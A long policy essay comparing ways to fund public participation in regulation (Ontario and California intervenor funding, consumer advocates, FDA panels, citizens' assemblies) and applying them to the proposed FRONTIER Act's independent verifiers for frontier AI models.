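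The article calls its own case "purely theoretical", and the theory is about enforcing existing rules. It says that a single group would be too narrow a basis for participation in writing rules. Approving a frontier model falls somewhere between enforcing rules and writing them. The FRONTIER Act's central test, for example, depends partly on values, so several groups with different values would suit it better than one.

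The essay *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate how subtly interest groups exert influence, so giving such groups regulatory powers would probably not serve the general welfare. They accept that most of the groups would have interests of their own. The groups they propose include trade unions on workplace safety, car rental firms on the quality of cars, and flour millers on the price of wheat. Ayres and Braithwaite value these groups partly because having a stake in the outcome makes a group knowledgeable. The disagreement is over whether competition among interested groups produces results close enough to the public interest, which the theory cannot settle.

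### Ontario's experiment, 1989 to 1996

Ontario had by then begun to test the funding part of the idea. Two of its regulatory boards had tried to pay intervenors in advance, but a court ruled in 1985 that they needed the legislature's permission. The province funded groups in selected hearings until April 1989, when the *Intervenor Funding Project Act* (1990), first passed in 1988, took effect. The Act covered hearings on energy and environmental projects.

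The process began with a public notice of hearing, which had to state that intervenors could apply for money. The board then decided which groups to admit as intervenors and gave them a deadline for applications. If anyone applied, the board could not proceed with the hearing until a funding panel had decided every application, so groups did not have to start a case before they knew whether they could afford it.

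The panel was usually one member of the board, who could not decide anything else in that hearing. This separation meant that the people judging the project had not already judged whether its critics deserved money. The panel could fund work only on issues that affected a significant part of the public and went beyond private interests. It then weighed eight factors:

1. The group represents a clearly identifiable interest that the hearing should take into account.
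2. Separate representation of that interest would help the board and contribute substantially to the hearing.
3. The group lacks the money to represent the interest adequately.
4. It has made reasonable efforts to raise money elsewhere.
5. It has an established record of concern for the interest.
6. It has tried to bring related interests together under one umbrella group.
7. It has a clear proposal for using the money.
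8. It has financial controls to ensure that it spends the money as intended.

Most of these eight criteria came from the Berger inquiry of the 1970s. The main additions were the duties to look for other money and to join forces. Panels generally expected a group to meet all eight, though they sometimes excused a failure that did not defeat the purpose of the Act.

A successful group received lawyers' fees at the legal aid rate, which was below what private clients paid. The panel capped other expenses, which the Act limited to items such as consultants, expert witnesses, copying and transcripts. It subtracted any money the group could reasonably get elsewhere. The project's proponent, the company or public body behind it, then paid on the dates the panel set. A proponent could object to being named as the payer, and the panel could reduce or refuse an award that would cause the proponent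 significant financial hardship.

Groups had to let the board inspect their accounts. If a group broke the funding conditions without good reason, the board could order it to repay the money and could hold its directors personally liable. A group could ask for more money during the hearing if circumstances changed, for example if another party's evidence took longer than expected. It could also claim costs at the end, which might cover the difference between legal aid rates and its lawyers' normal fees.

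In the first three years, panels awarded $25 million to 71 applicants in 22 hearings, but $23 million of this went to one hearing, on the long-term electricity plan of Ontario Hydro, the publicly owned power company. Awards in the other hearings ranged from $600 to $300,000 and averaged about $50,000.

Valiante and Bogart carried out the official evaluation, which the province published in 1992, and concluded that the Act had increased the level and quality of interventions. They found that the available evidence did not support the main objections, which were that groups spend other people's money carelessly, that lawyers and consultants gain the most, that the cost deters worthwhile projects, and that hearings take much longer. Intervenors, boards and proponents all overwhelmingly supported the principle of funding, even though the proponents were paying.

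The evaluation has weaknesses as evidence. It openly favours funding. Proponents no longer had to disclose what they spent on hearings, so nobody could compare that spending with the awards. The hearing that took most of the money never produced a decision, because Ontario Hydro withdrew its plan in January 1993 after presenting evidence for nearly two years.

In 1992 the province extended the Act for four more years, so a government could end the scheme by doing nothing. Valiante and Bogart warned in 1993 that financial pressure would influence the decision on whether to make it permanent. Proponents paid the awards, but some, such as Ontario Hydro, were public bodies. A Progressive Conservative government won office in 1995 promising lower spending and less regulation, and it let the Act expire on April 1, 1996, despite a favourable evaluation.

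### California's repayment after the case

California's programme has lasted much longer. A 1978 federal energy law encouraged states to reimburse intervenors in certain cases. California's utilities commission adopted rules for those cases in 1980 and extended them to other proceedings from 1981. The legislature wrote the programme into statute in 1984.

A group must first take part as a customer or as a representative of customers. California's *Public Utilities Code section 1804* then requires it to file a notice of intent within 30 days after the prehearing conference, where the judge and the parties organise the case. For example, the Utility Consumers' Action Network's *Notice of Intent to Claim Intervenor Compensation* concerns a request that Southern California Gas filed on June 15, 2026, to set new rates from January 2028. In the notice, the group also asks the judge to rule on its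 financial hardship, so that it can learn early whether it meets that test.

The hardship test suits groups of small customers. An individual must document that taking part would be a serious financial burden, but a group can show that each member's economic interest is small compared with the cost of participating effectively. The households in the earlier example, each facing a $20 increase, would easily pass.

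The group then pays its own costs, often for several years, and records its hours by issue. Once the commission issues the decision that closes the case, the group has 60 days to file a claim with its timesheets. According to CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Program* page, a claim without a timesheet is incomplete. The commission publishes hourly rate ranges for lawyers, experts and advocates by experience, based on a study of market rates.

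The group must also have made a substantial contribution, meaning that its evidence or argument materially helped the regulator decide. California defines this as a contribution to the adoption of the decision, in whole or in part. A judge reviews the record and may cut the claim for work that duplicated another party's, excessive hours, or issues on which the group did not help. The utility pays the award and recovers it from customers, although the commission pays some awards from a fund.

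AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile in 2011 led to a court dispute over what counts as a substantial contribution. Consumer groups opposed the deal before the commission, but AT&T withdrew before any decision. The commission repaid the groups anyway, and AT&T sued. In 2016 a state appeals court held that a group could be paid without a final decision, but only for contributions to orders or rulings the commission had actually made. The commission then awarded nearly the same amounts, and in 2018 the court criticised it again for failing to link the money to specific successes. By then, the California Legislature's *SB 512* (2016) had declared the state's intent that intervenors be compensated for substantial contributions to the commission's proceedings.

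The commission is supposed to decide each claim within 75 days. A state audit found that it met this deadline for only 6% of claims from 2008 to 2012, although the auditor judged that it scrutinised claims rigorously and generally followed the law. Westbrook and colleagues interviewed the head of one frequent participant, who had calculated that payment came an average of about 30 months after a case opened. At that pace, a group that began work on the Southern California Gas case in June 2026 would receive its money in December 2028. Some groups borrow at 9% or 10% interest to cover the wait, so they can lose money even if the commission repays them in full.

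### When to pay, on what test and from whose money

By July 2026, according to Westbrook and colleagues, thirteen American states had active programmes that paid outside groups to take part in utility cases. Only three still waited until a case had ended to pay. The table compares some of these arrangements and includes Canada's federal programme for environmental reviews as it began in 1991.

| Programme | When the group is paid | Source of the money | Limit | Who decides |
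|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, 1989–1996 | Before the hearing | The proponent | A ceiling on each award's expenses | A separate funding panel |
| California | After the decision | The utility, then its customers | None | The commission, after a judge's review |
| Michigan | As it spends, with the last 15% after a final report | Utilities, then customers | $2.1 million a year | An independent five-member board |
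| Indiana | As it spends | A trust built from utility settlements | The trust's yearly investment income | A five-member committee |
| Canada, federal (1991) | For preparation and participation | The government | $8.5 million over six years | The agency's head, on a committee's advice |

Paying groups after they take part protects the funder, because the regulator can see what it is paying for. But the group then bears the financial risk, which keeps out groups without savings. Payment in advance lets those groups take part but shifts the risk to the funder. Valiante and Bogart prefer it because it makes need the main test, and they note that a test based only on contribution can direct money to well-funded parties that would have taken part anyway. Michigan divides the risk by paying up to 85% as the group spends and holding back the rest until its board has approved a final report.

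Advance payment has not always brought in new groups. Maine once paid only at the end of a case, and nobody applied. In 2024 it began to offer money at the start, with no cap and no fixed deadline, but by May 2026 only one group had applied. Commission staff expect more applications when larger cases arrive, but Maine's experience suggests that money does little if few groups know about the process or have the skills to use it. Massachusetts opened its programme in July 2026 with advances of up to 20% for groups in serious hardship and staff whose job includes helping applicants.

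The test for payment also affects what groups argue. Illinois at first paid a group only if the commission adopted one of its material recommendations on a significant issue. Interviewees told Westbrook and colleagues that this discouraged groups from raising new or uncertain arguments. In 2025 the state granted seven payment requests totaling about $469,000, while the fund held over $6 million. Since June 2026 a group has qualified unless the commission finds its participation immaterial.

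A case in Washington State shows how a looser test can work. The Puyallup Tribe argued that a gas facility beside its reservation was unnecessary and dangerous, and the state's commission rejected most of its case. The Tribe still received $45,000 because the commission found its work focused and useful to many customers. Evidence about new AI risks is often uncertain, so a rule that pays only groups that win would discourage arguments a regulator might otherwise miss.

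Caps raise a similar problem. Idaho caps funding at $40,000 per case for all intervenors combined, whatever the size of the case. California has no cap, so a group can match its work to the issues, but customers face an open-ended cost. In Ontario, where the Act set no overall budget, one exceptionally complex hearing took 92% of the money. A fixed amount per review would be hard to defend for AI too, since checking a small update to a model may take far less work than examining a new one.

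Canada's federal programme uses public money, so it does not depend on a developer who can be ordered to contribute. It began by covering work before the hearing, such as comments on what the developer's environmental study should examine, which can matter more than arguing about the study later. The programme gave priority to people whose way of life or livelihood a project would directly affect, and discouraged the use of lawyers. Canada had also used public money to help groups take part in a dispute over a product. In 1985 the government cancelled the registration of the weedkiller alachlor, and its manufacturer, Monsanto, demanded a review. Public interest groups received $127,500, but the organisers held back half of each payment, which caused the groups problems.

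Public money depends on annual budgets, but requiring companies to pay doesn't guarantee funding either. Until 1984, British Columbia's utilities commission could make companies pay intervenors. The provincial government removed that power as an economy measure after one hearing in which the commission awarded $357,000, mostly to environmental and Aboriginal groups.

### An invented application for a frontier model

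This invented case shows how Ontario's factors might work for AI. A statute requires a licence to release a frontier model and includes Ontario's funding rules. A developer applies to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. An association of rural patients asks for funding to argue that small hospitals could not fix their systems quickly enough to resist attackers who used the model.

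The association's interest is easy to identify, and separate representation could help because government evaluators can measure how well the model breaks into a computer but may not know how long a rural hospital takes to install an update. A group that claimed to represent humanity's interest in safe AI would have more trouble with the first factor, even if its concerns were more serious. A rival developer worried about losing customers would fail the requirement that the issue go beyond private interests.

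The association has ten years of experience with hospital services and none with AI. It should still pass, because Ontario asked for a record of concern for the interest rather than for the technology. That distinction matters because few groups outside the industry have studied frontier models for long. The panel would also ask whether the association had tried to combine with similar groups. It might make sense for the association to join a nurses' union, but not a group of independent programmers who want the model released so that they can find and repair flaws themselves. The programmers also represent a public interest, and the panel might fund them separately.

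The association proposes to hire a security specialist for 300 hours at $300 an hour ($90,000), a hospital systems expert for 150 hours at $200 ($30,000), and a lawyer for 400 hours at a legal aid rate of $150 ($60,000). It also wants $40,000 of computing time to run its own tests, for a total of $220,000. It has raised $60,000 from donors, so the panel would consider an award of $160,000. But Ontario's Act did not cover computing time. The provincial government could add expenses by regulation and had added none by 1993. Without such a regulation, the award would fall to $120,000, and the association could criticise the developer's tests but not run its own.

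The cost would be small for a developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. It might be significant for a university releasing a model, but the panel could reduce the university's share. Fitting funding decisions into the timetable would be harder. If the review lasted 30 days, as the current American framework allows, Ontario's rule that the hearing must wait for those decisions could use up most of it. Oregon approves some organisations in advance for annual grants. A regulator could save time by approving groups each year in the same way and settling only the budget for a particular model when the developer applied.

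### Professional objectors and the developer's money

Critics say, with some basis, that funding creates professional objectors, groups that join cases because the work pays. One of the regulators and advocates whom Westbrook and colleagues interviewed said that some intervenors join only for the compensation, and California's auditor found that a few groups drew nearly all their revenue from the programme. Hourly payment also gives a group some reason to raise more issues than it needs to.

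Paid participants may become professionals, as the developer's lawyers already are, and a volunteer with no experience is unlikely to find the weak point in a long technical study. Several interviewees thought compensation works best when it supports people who take part full time. A fair criticism is that the same few organisations return while others stay away. California's way of paying makes this worse, because only an established group can wait 30 months for its money. A regulator can limit abuse by refusing to pay for duplicated work, as California does, or by asking for a plan and a final report, as Michigan does. These checks control quality, but they add paperwork that experienced groups handle more easily.

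The other objection is that a developer who pays its critics will gain influence over them. This depends mainly on who sets the amount. Ontario's proponents paid what the panel ordered and could not choose the recipients, though they could argue against a critic's application at the funding hearing. In Washington, the utilities have more say because they negotiate the funding rules with consumer groups before the commission approves them. Michigan avoids the direct link by dividing the cost among utilities of all sizes according to their revenue. A levy on every frontier developer would likewise let a group oppose one company without depending on its payments.

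A group may still depend on whoever approves its claim. In Wisconsin, where the commissioners decide, advocates reported that environmental groups had counted as representatives of the public under some commissioners and not under others. Independent boards reduce this risk but can be closed to outsiders. Indiana's trust has stayed out of politics since 1997, but its committee picks its own successors, publishes little about its awards and still includes two of its original five members. Because even regular applicants do not know who else has received money, rival groups cannot easily contest another group's place. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on such contests to keep the third party honest.

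## The case for official advocates and independent reviewers

Programmes like Ontario's and California's pay whichever groups come forward. Supporters of official advocates see this as a weakness. Groups choose their own cases, so a dull price increase may attract nobody, while a controversial project attracts several opponents. A group may also lose its donors or its only expert halfway through a long case. A permanent office could follow every important case, keep its specialists from year to year, and answer to elected officials for what it argued on the public's behalf.

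In the 1970s the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and his allies tried to create such an office for the whole US federal government. Their proposed agency would have represented consumers before other agencies and challenged those agencies' decisions in court, but it would have had no power to regulate. Business groups lobbied against it, and opponents argued that consumers disagree among themselves, so no single office could speak for all of them. The House of Representatives rejected the bill in February 1978 by 227 votes to 189. By then several states had already created advocates for utility customers.

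### State utility consumer advocates

More than 40 states now have an office that represents customers in cases about electricity, gas, water or telephone service. In Pennsylvania, the attorney general appoints the Consumer Advocate with the state senate's approval. In Ohio, the attorney general appoints a nine-member board with seats for residential customers, organised labour and family farmers, and the board hires the advocate. California's advocate works inside the utilities commission, but the governor appoints the director, so the commissioners cannot dismiss a director who opposes them.

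Utilities usually fund official advocates and pass the charge on to their customers. Pennsylvania caps its office's budget at 0.05% of the utilities' revenue within the state, so a household that pays $2,000 a year in utility bills contributes at most about $1. Because all customers pay, the office avoids the free-rider problem.

When a utility asks to raise its prices, the advocate can join the case as a party without proving financial hardship or waiting for its costs to be repaid. Its lawyers demand the company's documents, and its economists and engineers work out what the company needs. The office has an intervenor's full rights, including an appeal in court, and often negotiates a settlement. Pennsylvania's advocate can also start a case, and may stay out of one after considering its effect on consumers and what the office can afford.

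An official advocate depends on politicians for its budget, so it risks losing funding if it annoys a powerful industry. In 2011 Ohio's legislature sharply cut its consumer advocate's funding and barred the office from running a call centre for complaints. Consumers also disagree about what their advocate should seek. California's law resolves this by directing its advocate to seek the lowest possible rates consistent with safe and reliable service, so a customer who would pay more for cleaner power needs someone else to argue for it.

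An AI advocate would be cheap to fund in the same way. At Pennsylvania's ceiling, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would pay $2.5 million, enough for several lawyers and technical specialists for a year. The office could also obtain security clearances for its staff, who could then read evidence that the government would never give to a campaign group. Deciding what to argue would be harder than it is for a utility advocate, who can usually ask for a lower price, because some members of the public want a powerful model released quickly and others want it delayed. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not provide for such an office.

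### Help without advocacy

A regulator can also help people take part without representing them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate gas pipelines, hydroelectric dams and wholesale electricity prices. Congress provided for an Office of Public Participation there in 1978, but the commission did not open one until 2021.

A landowner who receives a notice about a pipeline can phone FERC's Office of Public Participation. Staff will find the case, explain the difference between commenting and intervening, confirm the deadline and show the landowner how to file. *About the Office of Public Participation* says that the office "does not advocate" in cases and helps people whatever their views. The office also has no part in the commission's decisions, so its staff can talk freely with people involved in a contested case, which the officials who decide the case generally cannot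 do.

The office answered 167 inquiries in 2021 and 733 in 2025, according to FERC's *2025 Annual Report*. It also mails people near proposed projects copies of important documents with a plain-language summary. It sent 16,831 of these in 2025, up from 216 in 2022. Demand seems to be growing, since FERC's *2026 Mid-Year Update* reports more than 435 inquiries in six months. These figures show that people want the help, but they do not measure whether it changed any decisions.

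Neutral help can also benefit developers. An executive at Cheniere Energy, which exports natural gas, praised the office because its support "enhanced the credibility of our outreach". A landowner might welcome the same support but would still have no lawyer or engineer. The office makes it easier to find out how to take part, but that is a small part of what it takes to contest a technical study. A similar office for AI would be most useful where a formal procedure already exists, for example if the Commerce Department invited comments on rules under the FRONTIER Act.

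### Expert committees with public members

When the FDA wants outside advice on a drug, it can convene a standing committee of about a dozen specialists, mostly academic doctors and statisticians, whom it appoints for up to four years. Members disclose their investments and research funding, and anyone with a conflict of interest must stay out of the meeting unless the agency grants a waiver.

A drug committee also includes a consumer representative and a drug industry representative from a company that the decision does not directly affect. The industry representative cannot vote, but the consumer representative usually can, unlike the one on a device panel. The FDA may add a patient with the disease in question. In April 2025 the agency announced that it would stop appointing employees of regulated companies as members wherever the law allowed.

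Consumer organisations help choose the consumer member, and candidates need both ties to a consumer or community group and the ability to analyse scientific data. Supporters of skilled representation want this combination because someone who understands a drug trial can ask, in front of the people who ran it, whether the benefit it measured would matter to patients.

The company and FDA staff publish their analyses before the meeting, often only two business days ahead. At the meeting, both present their evidence and answer the members' questions. The committee then votes on questions the FDA has written, but the FDA makes the decision and can reject the committee's advice. A consumer member has one of a dozen votes, no staff to reanalyse the data, and no right to appeal.

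The agency also decides whether to hold a meeting, though it must give its reasons if it does not consult a committee about a drug with a new active ingredient. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs. An advocate who can join a case without an invitation gives the public a stronger guarantee than a committee that the regulator can decline to convene.

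The FRONTIER Act includes part of this model. It calls for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise the government on whether to grant or revoke a reviewer's licence. The bill does not require the panels to include a representative of consumers or any other part of the public.

### Licensed reviewers for AI

The reviewers would be the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that helped develop the idea, argues that AI changes too quickly for fixed government testing rules. It wants the law to set one public standard and license competing organisations to work out how to test against it. The government would revoke the licence of any organisation whose work failed in practice. Some developers also support outside review. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI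 asked for independent audits in a policy paper in June. In the autumn, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act creates two kinds of outside reviewer. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a verification organisation, which judges whether the framework is good enough. The distinction matters because a developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

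To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that sets out its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors and how it will keep its methods up to date. The government must revoke the licence if the organisation departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or relies on obsolete methods. It must also revoke the licence if a model the organisation verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This exception gives organisations a reason to put their doubts in writing.

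The developer must give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer may impose only security measures that are narrowly designed to protect its secrets, and the verifier's report must describe any serious limit on access. The verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a critical one. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The bill exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public cannot use it to get the rest.

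Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft bill includes a similar duty, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on reporting by Politico. But as reported, its 72 hours begin when the evaluator completes the assessment. If a two-month review uncovered an imminent danger on day 10, the verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have to report it by about day 13. The evaluator under Anthropic's draft could wait until after day 60, though most would probably report it sooner.

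The table compares the two proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, takes the size thresholds from a policy framework Anthropic published in June, so those in the draft bill may differ.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a reviewer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
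| Reviewer's status | Licensed, after proving its independence and submitting its methods | Registered with the Commerce Department |
| Frequency | Continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months | Periodic evaluation |
| Urgent warning | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
| Payment | The developer retains the verifier; the government writes the conflict-of-interest rules | The developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
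| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Anthropic's thresholds would cover smaller developers. A company with $600 million in yearly AI revenue would need an evaluator under Anthropic's draft but would fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a verifier, though it might still need an annual auditor. But registration may require much less of a reviewer than a licence does. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

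The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from tying an annual auditor's fee to the results, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. It has no such rules for verification organisations, although they make the more important judgement. The Commerce Department could close this gap, since it would have to write rules on these organisations' conflicts of interest and make them disclose their funding. Congress could also close it, since Representative Trahan had not released the full text of the revised bill by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

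### The December 31 deadline

The White House has asked companies to hire outside reviewers without waiting for a statute. On September 29, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls and have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them, and a board committee receives the reports.

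On December 3, officials met the companies to set dates. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". The board committees will aim to hold their first meeting by January 31, 2027, and the companies promised minimum standards for their internal controls by the same date.

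The deadline therefore applies to hiring an auditor, who need not have examined anything by December 31. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or which standards they use. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. So a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor of its choice to apply standards the industry had agreed on and report to the company's own board. The reported terms do not require a public report or a warning to the government about danger.

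Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that government officials have distrusted many of the best-qualified reviewers because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A company that wants to stay on good terms with the administration may avoid the reviewers most likely to find fault, even if the accord leaves it free to hire them.

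### Whether a developer's reviewer can represent the public

A reviewer can take a developer's money and stay independent if the developer does not choose the reviewer or set the amount. Utilities pay for Pennsylvania's advocate but do not choose the recipient or the amount, and the same was true of the companies that paid Ontario's intervenors. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer would choose among licensed verifiers, and the July text does not stop it from replacing one it found too strict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah's legislators are considering the same problem with AI audits.

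Competition, which Fathom counts as a strength, could make this worse if verifiers win customers by being lenient. The threat of losing a licence works well against frequent failures but badly against rare ones. If a lenient verifier's approvals led to a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it would take about a century on average for a disaster to expose it. The government would have to catch it earlier, and the bill allows officials to order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings.

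The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the market for verifiers. It would count them, examine threats to their independence from the industry and recommend changes in the law. Congress would learn, for example, if the same two firms were reviewing every developer. The first report is due a year after enactment, but the licensing rules alone could take six months, and developers then have a year from when the government licenses the first available verifier to retain one. The first report might therefore appear before verifiers had done much work. The office cannot revoke a licence, so a warning would have no effect until officials or Congress acted on it.

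Financial auditing has dealt with this conflict of interest for decades. Companies in the United States pay their own auditors, yet in 1984 the Supreme Court described the auditor as a "public watchdog" whose ultimate allegiance is to creditors, shareholders and investors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the account. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits.

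Congress responded in 2002 by letting companies keep paying their auditors but limiting the power this gave them. Independent directors now choose the auditor, auditors cannot sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and a public board inspects their work. The board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they examined in 2024, though they concentrate on riskier ones. The White House accord also relies on independent directors, but it has no equivalent of the inspection board.

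A pollution-audit experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence on who should pay. Factories there hired and paid private auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied 473 factories. For about half of them, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and a second team re-measured some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. Because the economists made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. It still suggests that Congress could improve the FRONTIER Act by having the government assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers.

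Defenders of developer-paid review can reply that continuous access matters more than who pays the reviewer. An outside group with independent funding still sees only what the developer discloses. A verifier inside the company can read test results as they arrive, question engineers and notice that a model has changed since the last assessment. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, similarly argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen, though he also wants the verification to be independent.

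The reply is right about finding problems, but the Enron case shows that a reviewer may not act on them. Andersen had staff working permanently in Enron's offices, and some of them understood the risks, but the firm had too little reason to act against a client worth $52 million a year. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by sending reports straight to the government and making an urgent warning compulsory. But the warning is required only if the verifier judges a risk to be both catastrophic and imminent, and a verifier that feared losing its client could decide that the evidence fell just short.

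Even an honest verifier would do a different job from a public advocate, because it would apply only the bill's test of benefits against catastrophic risk. In the invented case of the rural patients' association, the verifier might measure how well the model attacks hospital software and whether the developer's safeguards hold. Nobody would be responsible for arguing that small hospitals need six more months to prepare. The association could not question the verifier, and patients could not sue it for carelessness, because the bill gives licensed verifiers immunity from claims over catastrophic harm unless someone can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

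## The case for panels of ordinary citizens

A verification organisation can estimate how dangerous a model is, and a funded intervenor or official advocate can argue for a particular interest. Supporters of citizens' panels think someone must still decide how much danger is acceptable in return for the model's benefits, and that ordinary people should help decide. They propose citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Consensus conferences, a smaller version with about 15 members, began in Denmark in the 1980s.

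Supporters favour a lottery partly because organised groups are unrepresentative too. Olson's theory predicts that people with a large individual stake organise more easily than people with a small one. Funding does not fully correct this, because it mostly goes to groups that already exist. In the invented application, the rural patients and the programmers might both win funding, while people who belong to no association would have no one to represent them. Lars Klüver of the Danish Board of Technology, which ran the Danish conferences, told Times Higher Education before Britain held its first one in 1994 that "the direct interests will always be heard" and that the conferences gave more diffuse interests a say. Hendriks (2005) describes the panels as places where politically unorganised people can form an informed view together.

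The other argument concerns values. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) points out that when the science is uncertain, a decision may rest largely on the values of the experts involved, which carry no more inherent weight than anyone else's. An engineer knows better than a bus driver how likely a model is to help someone attack a hospital, but has no special authority on whether faster software repairs justify that risk. The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against catastrophic risk requires this kind of judgement. Supporters accept that most people know little about the technology, so they want panels to learn about it before they answer.

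### How a panel works

The board helped choose the members of the Danish panels, whom Participedia, a database of participation projects, describes as citizens selected by lot. Volunteers wrote a letter about their background and reasons for volunteering, and the board picked about 15 who roughly reflected the population and had no special knowledge of the topic or interest in it (Context Institute).

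The board's choice matters because small random groups often miss minorities. If 5% of the population belongs to a group, a purely random panel of 15 has a 46% chance of including none of its members. For a panel of 100, the chance falls below 1%. Organisers can correct for age, sex, region or occupation, but they cannot easily correct for any greater interest in politics among volunteers.

The panel met for a preparatory weekend, discussed a background paper and wrote the questions it wanted experts to answer. An oversight committee of experts and interested parties supervised the process so that no single side controlled the briefing. At the conference, which lasted three or four days, the experts answered the questions and the panel wrote a report, looking for wording that everyone could accept. On the last day the experts could correct factual errors, but they had no influence on the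 panel's attitudes, according to the board's description, which the Co-Intelligence Institute reproduces. This rule puts the argument about values into practice by giving experts the last word only on facts. The process took about six months.

### Consensus conferences in Denmark

The board sent each report to members of Parliament. Members could also request a conference several months before they had to decide on an issue, according to the encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences*.

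The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund work on animal gene technology in a research programme. The timing suggests that the panel had some influence, but the politicians may already have had doubts. Marris and Joly note that gene technology was then at an early stage, which probably helped, since Parliament could still shape the research without taking a product away from anyone. In September 1995 another panel considered gene therapy. Its tasks included advising whether Denmark should allow the treatment at all, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995).

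Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish Parliament for *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. He concluded that citizen panels can help elected bodies assess a technology but cannot replace them, and that panels are more likely to be effective where civil society is strong. The second conclusion counts against preferring panels to organised groups. A panel breaks up after it reports, so groups that already follow the issue have to appeal, demand more data or complain a year later that nobody acted.

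### GM Nation

In 2003 the British government was considering whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It commissioned a science review, an economic study and GM Nation?, a public debate. According to the debate's official evaluators, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the government also promised to take lay views into account along with those of its expert advisers.

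An independent board with members from across the range of opinion ran the GM Nation debate. The board first held nine workshops to find out what people wanted to discuss, eight of them with members of the public who were not already involved in the issue. Over six weeks in June and July 2003, about 20,000 people attended more than 600 open meetings, and the board received 36,553 questionnaires. Anyone could take part in this stage, so most of the debate was closer to public comment than to a citizens' panel.

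The exception was ten closed groups, whose 77 members the organisers recruited to reflect the population. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members read official material, looked for other material themselves and kept diaries.

The official report found general unease, little support for early commercial growing, and attitudes that hardened as people became more involved (summarised in Times Higher Education, *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*, 2003). John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP, later told Parliament that the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed commercial growing. But in a representative survey of 1,363 people that the evaluators commissioned just after the debate, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither (Ipsos, *GM Food*). The two results are not directly comparable, because the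 survey question was about food and Whittingdale's figure was about crops. Still, Rowe and colleagues confirmed that the debate's participants were more negative than the wider public.

The closed groups come closer to showing what ordinary people think once they are informed. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, just over half of the participants in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances, while the closed groups preferred delay to abandonment. Over the two weeks, their members became more convinced of the medical benefits but also more worried about long-term health effects. Learning more did not simply bring them round to the experts' view, as officials who blamed opposition on ignorance might have expected. However, the sample was only 77 people, and nobody tracked a similar group that did not take part, so the news that summer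 may have caused some of the change.

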